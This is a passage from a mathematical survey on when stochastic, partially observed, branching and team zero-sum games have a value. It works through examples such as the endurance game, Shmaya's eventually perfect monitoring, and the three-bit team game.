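| Maximizer plays 1 | The Maximizer loses | The Maximizer wins |

The Maximizer also wins by visiting the marked state infinitely often. The value is 1, but the game has no value in memoryless strategies. Suppose the Maximizer plays 1 with probability $r$ in every round and the Minimizer does so with probability $q$. If $r > 0$, the Maximizer eventually plays 1 and wins with probability $q$. If $r = 0$, the Maximizer wins when $q < 1$ and loses when $q = 1$. A Minimizer who knows $r$ can win by choosing $q = 0$ if $r > 0$ and $q = 1$ if $r = 0$. A Maximizer who knows $q$ can win by choosing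 $r = 0$ if $q < 1$ and $r = 1$ if $q = 1$. The gap between the upper and lower values in memoryless strategies is therefore 1.

Both $r$ and $q$ range over the compact set $[0,1]$, and the payoff is quasi-concave in $r$ and quasi-convex in $q$, as Sion's theorem requires. But the payoff is not upper semicontinuous in $r$, because against $q = 1$ the Maximizer wins for every positive $r$ but loses at $r = 0$. If each side may secretly toss a coin before the game to choose between memoryless strategies, the game becomes matching pennies and has value 1/2, which is still not the true value.

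To win with probability close to 1, the Maximizer divides the rounds into phases of fixed lengths. In phase $i$ they play 1 with a small probability $\varepsilon_i$ until the play visits the marked state, and then play 0 for the rest of the phase. The first time the Minimizer plays 0 in a phase, the Maximizer loses with probability at most $\varepsilon_i$, and otherwise visits the marked state or has already won. If the Minimizer plays 1 throughout a long phase, the Maximizer very likely plays 1 at some point and wins. With $\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon/2^{i+1}$ and long enough phases, the total risk is at most $\varepsilon$. The step counter gives the current phase, and the bit records whether the play has visited the marked state during that phase.

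If the Maximizer has only a step counter, the probability $r_n$ of playing 1 in round $n$ cannot depend on what the Minimizer has done. If the sum of the $r_n$ is infinite, the Minimizer always plays 0, and the Maximizer almost surely loses. If the sum is finite, the Minimizer plays 0 until the remaining terms add up to less than $\varepsilon$ and plays 1 from then on. With probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ the Maximizer then never plays 1 again, so the play never returns to the marked state. Finite memory without a counter also guarantees nothing, because the Maximizer cannot keep lowering the risk from phase to phase.

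### Lifting strategies from one player to two

One-player games against chance are much easier to analyse, so it would be useful to find the memory they require and apply the answer to two-player games. If both players have optimal pure memoryless strategies for an objective in all finite one-player games, they also have them in all finite turn-based games. Dantam and Mayr proved in 2026 that the corresponding result fails for randomised strategies. They construct a tail objective for which each player has optimal memoryless randomised strategies when playing alone, but the Maximizer needs infinite memory to play optimally in some two-player games, even without chance moves.

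Hugo Gimbert and Edon Kelmendi found that finite memory does carry over for tail objectives where interleaving two plays never gives the Maximizer a worse result than the worse of the two. The Maximizer remembers the last choice the Minimizer made at each Minimizer state. If there are $k$ such states with two options each, this takes $k$ bits, or $2^k$ memory modes, in addition to what one-player strategies need. Dantam and Mayr's exponential lower bound, for games where several long-run averages must be positive at once, shows that this extra memory is sometimes unavoidable.

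Some objectives need less memory. In a mean-payoff-parity game, every state has a number called its colour. The Maximizer wants a positive long-run average reward and wants the largest colour that occurs infinitely often to be even. When playing alone, the Maximizer has an optimal strategy that is randomised and memoryless. Against an opponent, the Maximizer needs as many memory modes as there are even colours.

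### Several probabilities at once

In all these games, each pair of strategies gives one expected payoff. Winkler and Weininger (2021), in *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives*, study objectives that refer to several probabilities. In their example, a fair coin decides which player moves, and that player sends the play to one of two targets, where it ends. The Maximizer wants at least one of the targets to have a high probability. If the Maximizer picks the first target with probability $p$ and the Minimizer picks it with probability $q$, the play reaches it with probability $(p+q)/2$. The larger of the two targets' probabilities is then

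$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p + q - 1|.$$

If the Maximizer commits to $p$, the Minimizer can choose $q = 1 - p$, which gives both targets probability 1/2. If the Minimizer commits to $q$, the Maximizer can always pick the target that the Minimizer favours, which then has probability at least 3/4, with equality at $q = 1/2$. The lower value is therefore 1/2 and the upper value is 3/4.

The sets of mixtures are compact and the payoff is continuous, but the payoff is not quasi-concave in the Maximizer's mixture. Against $q = 1/2$, both $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ yield 3/4, while $p = 1/2$ yields only 1/2. Drawing $p$ at random before the game does not help, because the probabilities of the targets average over that draw too.

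The two targets may also have separate thresholds $x$ and $y$. Sets of pairs $(x, y)$ then replace the lower and upper values. A Maximizer who commits can ensure that the first target has probability at least $x$ or the second has probability at least $y$ exactly when $x \le 1/2$ or $y \le 1/2$. A Maximizer who replies can do so exactly when $x + y \le 3/2$.

If the Maximizer wants both targets to have a high probability, the payoff is the smaller of the two probabilities, $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12|p+q-1|$. This is concave in $p$, as the minimax theorem requires, but it is not quasi-convex in $q$. A Maximizer who commits first can guarantee only 1/4, by choosing $p = 1/2$. A Maximizer who replies to $q$ can choose $p = 1 - q$ and get 1/2.

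Games with several objectives are easier to solve when they are determined. *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (2016) gives an algorithm for that case. It also shows how to decide whether a stopping game, which ends with probability 1 however the players act, is determined.

In *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) study finite turn-based games whose objectives combine conditions with "and" and "or". Each condition requires a reachability or safety objective to hold with probability 1 or with positive probability, rather than with a probability that meets a numerical threshold. In one example, the Maximizer either stops in state $A$ or passes the move to the Minimizer, who ends the play in $B$ or $C$. The Maximizer wins if the play ends in $B$ with probability 1, or if $A$ and $C$ are each reached with positive probability.

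| | Minimizer always picks $B$ | Minimizer sometimes picks $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer always passes | $B$ is certain, so the Maximizer wins | $B$ is not certain and $A$ is impossible, so the Minimizer wins |
| Maximizer sometimes stops and sometimes passes | $B$ is not certain and $C$ is impossible, so the Minimizer wins | $A$ and $C$ are both possible, so the Maximizer wins |

A Maximizer who always stops loses, so the table covers every useful strategy. The table has the same pattern as matching pennies, but neither side can randomise between its two options. For example, a Maximizer who tosses a coin between always passing and sometimes stopping is one who sometimes stops. Neither side has a winning strategy. If we count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, semicontinuity is the hypothesis that fails. Against a Minimizer who sometimes picks $C$, the Maximizer wins with any small positive probability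 of stopping but loses when that probability is 0.

Graf and colleagues also identify which combinations of conditions always leave one side with a winning strategy. Combinations that use only "and" or only "or" do. Combinations that use both also do if all the conditions ask for probability 1, or if all ask for positive probability. The proof is short for positive-probability conditions joined by "and". If the Maximizer can meet each of $n$ conditions separately, they draw one of the $n$ strategies at random, and each event keeps at least $1/n$ of its positive probability. If they cannot meet one of the conditions, the Minimizer has a strategy that prevents it, and therefore prevents the whole combination.

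Determining the winner is also easier in these cases, where an algorithm can do it using memory at most polynomial in the size of the input. For unrestricted combinations, deciding whether the Maximizer can win is at least as hard as every problem solvable in nondeterministic exponential time.

### The entropy of a distribution

*Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (Krishna, Latha and colleagues, 2026) considers games whose position is a probability distribution over finitely many states, such as the distribution of a computing workload over servers. The Maximizer controls some of the servers and wants to spread the load, while the Minimizer controls the others and wants to concentrate it. The payoff in each round is the Shannon entropy $-\sum_s \mu(s)\log_2\mu(s)$ of the distribution $\mu$, which is 0 if all the load is on one server and $\log_2 n$ if $n$ servers share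 it equally. Round $t$, counting from 0, has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

A player who chooses between two routes with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 may be splitting the load in those proportions or sending all of it along one randomly drawn route. The same question arises for chance moves, which gives three readings of the game:

| Reading | Players' random choices | Chance moves |
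|---|---|---|
| Averaged distribution | Split the load | Split the load |
| Sampled profile | Draw one complete routing plan | Split the load |
| Sampled transition | Draw one complete routing plan | Draw one outcome for each server |

In both sampled readings, each pair of complete plans gives a definite number, and randomising averages these numbers, so the payoff is linear in each side's mixture. Every round is a finite matrix game, so von Neumann's theorem applies, and the discounted game has a value. Krishna and colleagues prove that both sides also have optimal strategies that depend only on the current distribution.

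In the averaged reading, a game with four servers and no chance moves has no value. Half the load starts on a server of the Minimizer's and half on one of the Maximizer's. They send fractions $x$ and $y$ of their halves to the second of two final servers and the rest to the first. From then on, the second server holds a share $z = (x+y)/2$ of the load, and the entropy is

$$h(z) = -z\log_2 z - (1-z)\log_2(1-z).$$

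Since $h(z)$ increases with the smaller of $z$ and $1-z$, this is the earlier game of reaching both targets on a different scale. If the Maximizer commits first, its best choice is $y = 1/2$. The Minimizer then sends all the load to one server, leaving an entropy of $h(1/4) \approx 0.811$. If the Maximizer instead replies to $x$, it can choose $y = 1 - x$ and get $h(1/2) = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, and counting the first round's entropy of 1, the lower value is about 0.830 and the upper value is 1. As in the two-target game, the payoff is not quasi-convex in the Minimizer's choice, because against $y = 1/2$, sending all the load to either server leaves an entropy of 0.811, but splitting it equally raises the entropy to 1.

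In the sampled readings, the same game is matching pennies. The entropy is 0 if both sides choose the same final server and 1 otherwise, so the value is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 1/2 = 0.55$. This is less than even the lower value of the averaged game. Krishna and colleagues prove that the sampled value can never exceed that lower value, because entropy is concave, which means the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies.

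A secret coin toss restores the value in the four-server game. Suppose the Minimizer tosses a fair coin before the game and sends everything to the first final server after heads and to the second after tails. The expected entropy is then

$$\tfrac12\, h\!\left(\tfrac{y}{2}\right) + \tfrac12\, h\!\left(\tfrac{1-y}{2}\right) \le h\!\left(\tfrac14\right)$$

for every $y$, again because entropy is concave. The upper value falls to the lower value. However, the coin sends the whole of the Minimizer's load one way or the other, so a game that allows it no longer treats all randomness as a splitting of the load.

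## Games in which the players do not see everything

In nearly all the games so far, both sides know the whole past when they move. A player can lack information in three ways, and each affects the value differently.

| What a player does not see | Example | Does the game have a value? |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's current move | Matching pennies in every round | Yes, by Martin's theorem, if the move sets are finite and the payoff is bounded and Borel |
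| Past moves, until some later round | Each side learns the other's moves two rounds late | Yes, by Shmaya's theorem, if the move sets are finite and the objective is Borel |
| A move or a state, ever | Chance picks one of several objectives and tells only the Maximizer | Not always |

A hidden state does not prevent a game from having a value if neither side ever learns anything about it. Suppose chance picks the objective $W_k$ with probability $p_k$, without this being revealed to either side, and all moves are visible. Arieli and Levy (2009), in *Infinite Sequential Games with Perfect but Incomplete Information*, point out that one can then average over the objectives, so that the payoff of a play $h$ is the total probability of the objectives that contain it. This payoff is bounded and Borel, so Martin's theorem applies if the move sets are finite. The game may have no value when one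 side knows more than the other.

### Moves that come to light later

In the games that Shmaya studied, two players take turns choosing from a finite set of moves. Before each move, a player gets information about the earlier moves, which may be partial (for example, that at least one of the opponent's last two moves was "left"). The players remember their own moves and everything they have learned. Simultaneous moves are the special case in which one player sees the other's moves one turn late.

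Monitoring is eventually perfect if, for any two different infinite plays, each player can tell them apart from some stage on. The delay may depend on the play. Shmaya proved that every game with such monitoring and a Borel objective has a value.

His endurance game shows what the condition does. Each side stays or leaves, and the Maximizer moves first. The Maximizer wins if it leaves at some point and the Minimizer does not leave afterwards.

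| Who eventually sees the other's moves | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0 | 0 |
| Neither side | 0 | 1 |
| Only the Maximizer | 1/2 | 1 |

If both sides eventually see the moves, the Minimizer can stay until learning that the Maximizer has left, and then leave. This works however long the delay is. If neither side sees anything, each side in effect picks a leaving time in advance, and the side that replies can pick a later one, as in Wald's game.

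If only the Maximizer sees the other player's moves, the upper value is still 1, because a Maximizer who knows the probability of the Minimizer leaving at each time can leave so late that the Minimizer almost certainly won't leave afterwards. The lower value rises to 1/2. The Maximizer can guarantee this by tossing a fair coin, leaving at once after heads and, after tails, leaving only after seeing the Minimizer leave. A Minimizer who leaves at some point loses after tails, and one who never leaves loses after heads.

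No Maximizer strategy guarantees more than 1/2. Let $p$ be the probability that the Maximizer leaves at some point if the Minimizer never does. If $p \le 1/2$, the Minimizer never leaves and loses with probability $p$. Otherwise the Minimizer waits until the probability that the Maximizer has already left is close to $p$, then leaves and loses with probability close to $1-p$.

### Letting chance make the draws

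Martin's proof uses subgames that start at a history both sides know. If each side sees the other's moves two stages late, the only such history is the start of the game, so the proof does not carry over directly. Shmaya instead builds a second game in which everything is public.

The construction requires, for every stage $m$, a later stage $k(m)$ by which the opponent knows the move made at stage $m$ in every play. Such a stage always exists, because otherwise there would be, at every later stage, two plays that differ at stage $m$ but still look the same to the opponent. By König's lemma, there would then be two infinite plays that differ at stage $m$ and that the opponent could never tell apart, which contradicts eventually perfect monitoring.

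In the second game, the player whose turn it is announces a plan instead of moving. The plan gives the probability of each move for every observation the player might have made in the original game. Chance draws the move with these probabilities and reveals it publicly at stage $k(m)$. This is a turn-based game with chance moves, so it has a value $v^*(W)$ for every Borel objective $W$.

Announcing the odds does not help the opponent. Suppose the Minimizer has a near-optimal strategy in the original game and announces its odds stage by stage. Any Maximizer strategy against these announcements corresponds to one in the original game, because chance publishes only moves that the Maximizer would know there too. Hence $v^*(W)$ is at most the original upper value $\overline v(W)$ and, by the same argument for the Maximizer, at least the lower value $\underline v(W)$, in each case up to a small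 error.

So far $v^*(W)$ lies between the two values but does not force them together. Shmaya closes the gap with the compact approximation that comes with Martin's theorem. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a compact set $W_0$ inside $W$ with $v^*(W_0) > v^*(W) - \varepsilon$. For a compact objective, an ordinary minimax theorem gives the original game a value. Therefore

$$\underline v(W) \ge \underline v(W_0) = \overline v(W_0) \ge v^*(W_0) - \varepsilon > v^*(W) - 2\varepsilon.$$

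Exchanging the players gives $\overline v(W) < v^*(W) + 2\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, the lower and upper values are equal.

The proof uses the finiteness of the move sets to find the deadlines, to make the sets of pure strategies compact, and to apply Martin's theorem to the second game. Plans involve probabilities, which can take infinitely many values, so Shmaya lets the players announce only probabilities from a finite list, which gets finer from stage to stage. Rounding the probabilities at each stage $n$ by at most $\varepsilon/2^n$ changes the probability of winning by less than $\varepsilon$ in total. Wald's game is a counterexample to Shmaya's theorem when the move sets are infinite.

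The reduction also fails if some moves stay hidden. Suppose that, in the endurance game where only the Maximizer sees the other player's moves, the Maximizer must announce the probability of leaving at each stage. The Minimizer can then leave as soon as the probability that the Maximizer is still there falls below 1/2. This limits the Maximizer to at most 1/2, although the upper value of the original game is 1.

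The theorem extends Shmaya's result on tests of weather forecasters by showing that a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass tests based on daily predictions about any finite number of days ahead. Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni found a test that such a forecaster cannot pass, but it requires predictions about the infinite future, and the corresponding game does not have eventually perfect monitoring.

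### Noisy observations

Players may also learn about moves from random signals. Suppose the opponent secretly chooses left or right, and a coin then lands heads in each later round with probability 0.6 if the choice was left and 0.4 if it was right. The player cannot be certain of the choice after any finite number of rounds, but can identify it from the long-run share of heads.

*Determinacy of Games with Stochastic Eventual Perfect Monitoring* (Arieli and Levy, 2015) compares two ways to extend Shmaya's condition to random signals. The weaker condition requires that, in the long run, each player's signals distinguish any two different infinite plays with probability 1. The stronger condition requires the signals to distinguish, in the same sense, any two random ways of playing that, outside events of probability 0, have no plays in common. For Borel objectives, only the stronger condition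 guarantees that the game has a value. The two conditions are equivalent when signals are not random.

The 2015 paper also allows chance to choose among finitely many states at each stage. It left open whether Shmaya's theorem holds for general bounded Borel payoffs, even without noise. Shmaya's proof does not extend to these payoffs because it approximates the objective by closed sets, and there may be no corresponding approximation for general payoffs such as the one in Sorin's game.

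### Only one side knows the objective

Suppose now that one of finitely many Borel objectives is chosen at random, and only the Maximizer learns which. The sides then take turns, and both see every move. In their 2009 paper, Arieli and Levy proved that the game always has a value if there are two possible objectives, but may not have one if there are three.

With two objectives, $W_A$ and $W_B$, the proof applies Borel determinacy to each objective and to their union. Let $W_A$ have probability $p$.

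- If the Minimizer has a strategy that avoids both objectives at once, the value is 0.
- If the Maximizer can force either objective, the value is 1.
- If the Maximizer can force exactly one of them, the value is the probability that chance picks that one.
- In the remaining case, the Minimizer can avoid either objective but not both at once. The value is then the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. The Minimizer secures this by avoiding the likelier objective. The Maximizer secures it by forcing the union, since the play then lies in at least one of the two sets.

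The game with three objectives, $T$, $M$ and $B$, shows how this fails. In each round, the Maximizer chooses whether to wait or act, and then the Minimizer makes the same choice. Only the first action matters, along with the Minimizer's immediate response if the Maximizer acts first.

| Objective | Nobody ever acts | The Minimizer acts first | The Maximizer acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | The Maximizer loses | The Maximizer wins | The Maximizer wins if the Minimizer answers by waiting |
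| $M$ | The Maximizer loses | The Maximizer wins | The Maximizer wins if the Minimizer answers by acting |
| $B$ | The Maximizer wins | The Maximizer loses | The Maximizer loses |

Let each objective have probability 1/3. The upper value is 2/3. Suppose the Maximizer knows the Minimizer's strategy, and let $\varphi$ be the probability that the Minimizer ever acts if the Maximizer always waits. Under $B$, the Maximizer waits forever and wins with probability $1-\varphi$. Under $T$ and $M$, the Maximizer waits until a Minimizer who is going to act has almost certainly done so, and then acts. The Minimizer cannot tell $T$ from $M$, and each possible answer loses under exactly one of them. Up to a small error, the Maximizer therefore wins with probability

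$$\underbrace{\tfrac13(1-\varphi)}_{B} + \underbrace{\tfrac23\,\varphi}_{\text{Minimizer acts first}} + \underbrace{\tfrac13(1-\varphi)}_{\text{Maximizer acts first}} = \tfrac23.$$

The Minimizer can hold the Maximizer's probability of winning to at most 2/3 by never acting first and tossing a fair coin to choose the answer. The Maximizer then wins with probability at most 1 under $B$ and at most 1/2 under each of $T$ and $M$.

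The lower value is 1/2. Suppose the Minimizer knows the Maximizer's strategy, and let $\gamma$ be the probability, given $T$ or $M$, that the Maximizer ever acts if the Minimizer always waits. In both of the following replies, if the Maximizer acts, the Minimizer flips a fair coin to choose its response.

- If $\gamma \le 1/2$, the Minimizer never acts first. The Maximizer wins with probability at most $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac{\gamma}{2}$, which is at most 1/2.
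- If $\gamma > 1/2$, the Minimizer waits until a Maximizer who is going to act has almost certainly done so, and then acts. The Maximizer now always loses under $B$, and wins with probability close to $\tfrac23\left(\tfrac{\gamma}{2} + 1 - \gamma\right)$, which is less than 1/2.

The Maximizer can secure 1/2 by waiting forever under $B$ and tossing a fair coin under $T$ and $M$ to decide whether to act at once or never act. If the Minimizer never acts first, the Maximizer wins with probability $1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2$. If the Minimizer acts, the Maximizer loses under $B$ but gains 1/3 from the cases in which the coin toss made it wait, so the total is still 1/2.

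In this game, the objectives $T$ and $M$ are open, and $B$ is closed because it contains a single play. If all the objectives were open, or all closed, a game with finite move sets would have a value by the compactness argument. The number of objectives matters only when the outcome is a win or a loss. If we merge $T$ and $M$ into one state in which the Maximizer receives 1/2 for acting first, the calculation stays the same, so two states with general payoffs are enough for the game to have no value.

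A game can also fail to have a value when only one move is hidden. If the Maximizer, rather than chance, secretly chooses among $T$, $M$ and $B$, the lower value is still at most 1/2 and the upper value at least 2/3. Every later move is visible, so eventually perfect monitoring fails only at the first move.

### Hidden states and long-run payoffs

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began the study of repeated games with one-sided information in the 1960s. Chance picks a state from a finite set, and only the Maximizer learns which one. The two players then repeat a game forever, with payoffs that depend on the state. Aumann and Maschler proved that this game has a value when the payoff is the long-run average, and they gave a formula for it.

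Let $u(p)$ be the value of the game in which chance picks the state from the distribution $p$ and neither side knows the state. The concavification of $u$, $\operatorname{cav} u$, is the smallest concave function that is at least $u$ everywhere. Aumann and Maschler's value is $(\operatorname{cav} u)(p)$.

Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, studied other payoffs that stay the same when finitely many moves are changed. They proved that the lower value is still $(\operatorname{cav} u)(p)$, but the upper value can be larger.

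In their example there are two equally likely states, and the sides take turns playing left or right.

| Long-run behaviour | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The Minimizer plays left infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| The Minimizer plays left finitely often, the Maximizer infinitely often | −2 | 1 |
| Both play left finitely often | 0 | 0 |

If the Maximizer ignores the state and always plays right, the Minimizer can hold the payoff to 0 by also always playing right. The Maximizer does better by revealing state 2 half the time. To do this, the Maximizer always plays right in state 1, and in state 2 flips a fair coin once to choose between playing left forever and playing right forever. The Maximizer plays left with probability 1/4, and the payoff is then at least 1. When the Maximizer plays right, state 1 has probability 2/3 and the expected payoff is 0 whatever the Minimizer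 does, so the strategy guarantees an expected payoff of 1/4 overall.

A Minimizer who knows the Maximizer's strategy can hold the expected payoff to about 1/4. The Minimizer plays right for a long time and uses the Maximizer's moves to update the probability $p$ of state 1. By Lévy's zero-one law, the Minimizer can eventually tell, almost certainly, whether the Maximizer would play left infinitely often against a Minimizer who kept playing right. If so, the Minimizer keeps playing right, and the expected payoff is $1-3p$. If not, the Minimizer can get 0 by playing right forever or $2-3p$ by playing left forever, and chooses whichever is smaller. Either way, the expected payoff is at most $1 - \tfrac32 p$. The average of $p$ is still 1/2, so the overall expected payoff is at most 1/4, up to a small error.

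The upper value is 1/2. Suppose the Maximizer knows the Minimizer's strategy, and let $e$ be the probability that the Minimizer plays left infinitely often if the Maximizer always plays right. In state 1 the Maximizer does always play right, and expects $-e$. In state 2 the Maximizer plays right until it is almost certain which way the Minimizer will go. If the Minimizer is going to play left infinitely often, the Maximizer changes nothing and gets 2. Otherwise the Maximizer switches to playing left forever and gets at least 1. The total is at least

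$$\tfrac12(-e) + \tfrac12\big(2e + (1-e)\big) = \tfrac12,$$

up to a small error. The Minimizer can hold the payoff to 1/2 by always playing right, which concedes at most 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2.

The proof for the general lower value is similar. The Maximizer can secure $(\operatorname{cav} u)(p)$ by using the state only in a lottery at the start. For the opposite bound, the Minimizer computes the probabilities of the states from the Maximizer's strategy and moves, and plays near-optimally for the game in which nobody knows the state. Whenever the probabilities have changed noticeably, the Minimizer restarts with the new ones. The probabilities converge with probability 1, so the Minimizer restarts only finitely many times, and the rounds before the last restart do not affect the payoff. After it, the Maximizer's moves hardly depend on the state, so the payoff is at most about $u$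 at the current probabilities. Averaging over the possible final probabilities gives at most $(\operatorname{cav} u)(p)$.

The Minimizer must know the Maximizer's strategy to compute these probabilities, so the argument bounds the lower value but not the upper value. In Aumann and Maschler's games, the Minimizer does not need to know the strategy, because payoffs are averaged over rounds and the Minimizer can track what each round's payoff would have been in each state and adjust to that. A payoff that depends on the whole play need not split into payoffs for individual rounds.

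The failure does not depend on rare moves. Castellon Koltun and colleagues replace "infinitely often" with "in more than a tenth of the player's turns, in the long run" and get the same lower and upper values. Like an average, this payoff is unaffected by any set of rounds whose share of the game tends to 0. The general conditions under which a value exists remain open.

### Finite games with signals

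In the most general finite model, the players may see neither the state nor each other's moves. After each round, each player receives a private signal whose distribution depends on the state and the moves. Nathalie Bertrand, Blaise Genest and Hugo Gimbert asked in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides* whether one side must still win with positive probability or with probability 1.

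*Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals* shows that in a reachability game, either the Maximizer can reach the target with probability 1, or the Minimizer can make sure that no play reaches it, or each side has a strategy that wins with positive probability against every reply. In a Büchi game, if the Maximizer cannot visit the marked states infinitely often with probability 1, the Minimizer has a single strategy that, against every reply, gives a positive probability of only finitely many visits.

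The guarantee for winning with positive probability does not extend to all objectives. Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert note that in some games with objectives other than reachability, the Maximizer has no strategy that wins with positive probability against every reply, and the Minimizer has no strategy that wins with probability 1. We can build such a game by repeating the endurance game in which neither side sees the other's moves. A new contest starts when both sides have left. The Maximizer wins by winning infinitely many contests, or by leaving a contest in which the Minimizer then stays forever.

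A Minimizer who knows the Maximizer's strategy can leave so late that the Maximizer wins contest $k$ with probability at most $2^{-k}$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the Maximizer wins only finitely many contests. A Maximizer who knows the Minimizer's strategy can win each contest with probability at least 1/2, and so wins infinitely many, unless the Minimizer loses by staying in one forever. So each player has a winning reply to every strategy of the other, but neither has a strategy that works against every reply.

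When a winner exists, that player needs only finite memory, but the amount can be doubly exponential in the size of the game. The algorithms that find the winner take exponential or doubly exponential time, depending on the problem, and matching lower bounds show that this is unavoidable in general.

### Plays that split into copies

Matteo Mio introduced branching games to give meaning to certain formulas about probabilistic systems. In a branching state, the play splits into copies that continue separately, so a complete play is a tree and an objective is a set of trees. In *Game Semantics for Probabilistic Modal µ-Calculi* (Mio, 2012), players can base each choice only on the history of the copy in which they make it. Przybyłko (2018), in *Stochastic games and their complexities*, compares the copies to delegates who cannot communicate.

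A single split into two copies is enough to turn a turn-based game into matching pennies. The Maximizer picks 0 or 1 in one copy, the Minimizer picks 0 or 1 in the other, and the Maximizer wins if the numbers match. Neither player can see the other's choice, because it is made in a different copy.

Mio showed that branching games can encode all Blackwell games. One encoding creates a copy for every possible history of the Blackwell game, then splits each copy again so that each side chooses its next move without seeing the other's. A pure strategy in the branching game therefore specifies a move after every history, as in the Blackwell game. To find the winner, we start at the empty history, read off the two moves chosen there, go to the copy for the resulting history and repeat. This skips most of the copies and gives one infinite sequence of moves. The Maximizer wins if that sequence belongs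 to the original objective.

A player in a branching game may have to choose in one copy without remembering the choice made in another. Kuhn's theorem therefore fails, and choosing a whole pure strategy at random before the game can be better than randomising separately at each choice. *On the Complexity of Branching Games with Regular Conditions* (Przybyłko and Skrzypczak, 2016) gives an example with four copies. The Maximizer picks a bit in each of two copies, and the Minimizer picks a bit in each of the other two. The Maximizer wins if the Minimizer's bits differ or if all four bits are equal.

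| Strategies allowed | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0 | 1 |
| Separate randomisation in each copy | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| One draw for all copies | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With one draw, each side can choose between 00 and 11 by tossing a fair coin. With separate draws, a Maximizer who picks 0 with probabilities $a$ and $b$ gets 00 with probability $ab$ and 11 with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. At least one of these is at most 1/4, and the Minimizer can choose the matching pair. Similarly, a Minimizer who draws separately always leaves the Maximizer a reply that wins with probability at least 3/4.

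Even with one draw for all copies, a branching game may have no value. Przybyłko and Skrzypczak construct a finite arena without chance moves in which each player chooses a whole number or $\infty$. The play produces an endless sequence of copies, and a player's number is the position of the first copy in which that player says "stop", or $\infty$ if the player never does. The Maximizer wins if the Maximizer's number is finite and the Minimizer does not choose a larger finite number. The lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1, as in the endurance game without observation.

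The winning set here is the difference of two open sets of trees. If the winning set is open or closed, the game has a value in mixed strategies, even with chance moves, because the sets of pure strategies are compact and Glicksberg's theorem applies. A value is therefore guaranteed for a much smaller class of winning sets than in Blackwell games, which have a value for every Borel objective.

Games with some more complicated winning sets still have a value. In Mio's meta-parity games, the finished tree is the arena for a second game, in which each branching state belongs to one of the players, who picks a single copy to follow. The winner of that game wins the play. Mio proved that these games have a value in pure strategies, using an additional axiom of set theory that later work showed was unnecessary. Przybyłko proved the same for winning sets that a restricted kind of tree automaton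 can recognise.

Przybyłko and Skrzypczak conjectured that a value in mixed strategies also exists whenever the winning condition is built with "and", "or" and "not" from statements that some branch of the tree has a given regular property. Their counterexample does not fit this form, because deciding who wins requires comparing the positions of two choices made in different copies.

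## Coalitions that randomise jointly or independently

Most texts treat a coalition as a single player who makes all its choices, and its opponents as another, so the theorems about two players apply. When moves are simultaneous, the coalition's player picks an action for each member, so three members with two actions each become one player with eight actions. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, call such a player a "virtual player".

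The reduction assumes that all members know the same things whenever they move, because a single player has a single memory. It also assumes that they can draw their actions together, from a source of randomness hidden from the other side. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, describes how a team might do this. The members write several complete plans for the game, put each in an envelope, and draw one envelope before play starts. They need not even meet to draw it if they can feed a shared signal, such as the time on a clock, into the same random number generator. (An adversary who knows the procedure and can read the clock could repeat the draw, so something about it has to stay secret.)

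Some coalitions cannot randomise jointly. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2023) lists cases where the shared source of randomness is unreliable, missing or visible to the other team, and cases where players do not know in advance who is on their side. In one model of evolution, a species is a team whose members are its genes. Each gene's strategies are its variants, and the frequencies of the variants are independent across genes.

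### Three bits

The smallest example in which exchanging the supremum and infimum fails has two teammates and one adversary. Each picks a bit without seeing the others' choices. The team is the Maximizer and scores 1 if all three bits agree and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the teammates randomise independently, picking 0 with probabilities $x$ and $y$. The team's expected score is $xy$ if the adversary picks 0 and $(1-x)(1-y)$ if the adversary picks 1. The product of these two scores is $x(1-x) \cdot y(1-y)$, which is at most $1/16$, so the smaller score is at most $1/4$. The teammates achieve $1/4$ by each tossing a fair coin, so the lower value is $1/4$.

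If the adversary first commits to picking 0 with probability $z$, the teammates can both pick the adversary's likelier bit and score at least 1/2. When $z = 1/2$, the team's score is half the probability that the teammates agree, so they can score at most 1/2. The upper value is therefore 1/2, and the duality gap is 1/4.

With a shared hidden coin, the teammates can play 00 after heads and 11 after tails. They then match the adversary with probability 1/2 whatever the adversary does, so the gap closes. The coin does not change the upper value, because the side that replies can do as well without one. The same holds whenever a team faces a single adversary, so the whole gap in such games comes from what the team loses by committing first.

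A coin flip does not help the team if the adversary sees the result before moving. After the flip, any remaining draws are independent, and the adversary can respond to heads and tails separately. The team's guarantee is therefore an average of guarantees it could have had without the coin, each at most 1/4.

### Where the minimax proof breaks

A joint distribution on two bits assigns probabilities $p_{00}$, $p_{01}$, $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$ to the four pairs. Independent draws produce exactly the distributions with $p_{00}\,p_{11} = p_{01}\,p_{10}$, called product distributions. The set of product distributions is not convex, because it contains "always 00" and "always 11" but not their half-and-half mixture, which has $p_{00}\,p_{11} = 1/4$ and $p_{01}\,p_{10} = 0$.

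The separation proof of von Neumann's theorem uses convexity when it draws a line between the set $C$ of the Maximizer's payoff lists and the set $O$ of points whose coordinates all exceed the lower value. Here $C$ consists of the points $\big(xy,\ (1-x)(1-y)\big)$, which fill the region

$$\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2} \le 1, \qquad c_1, c_2 \ge 0.$$

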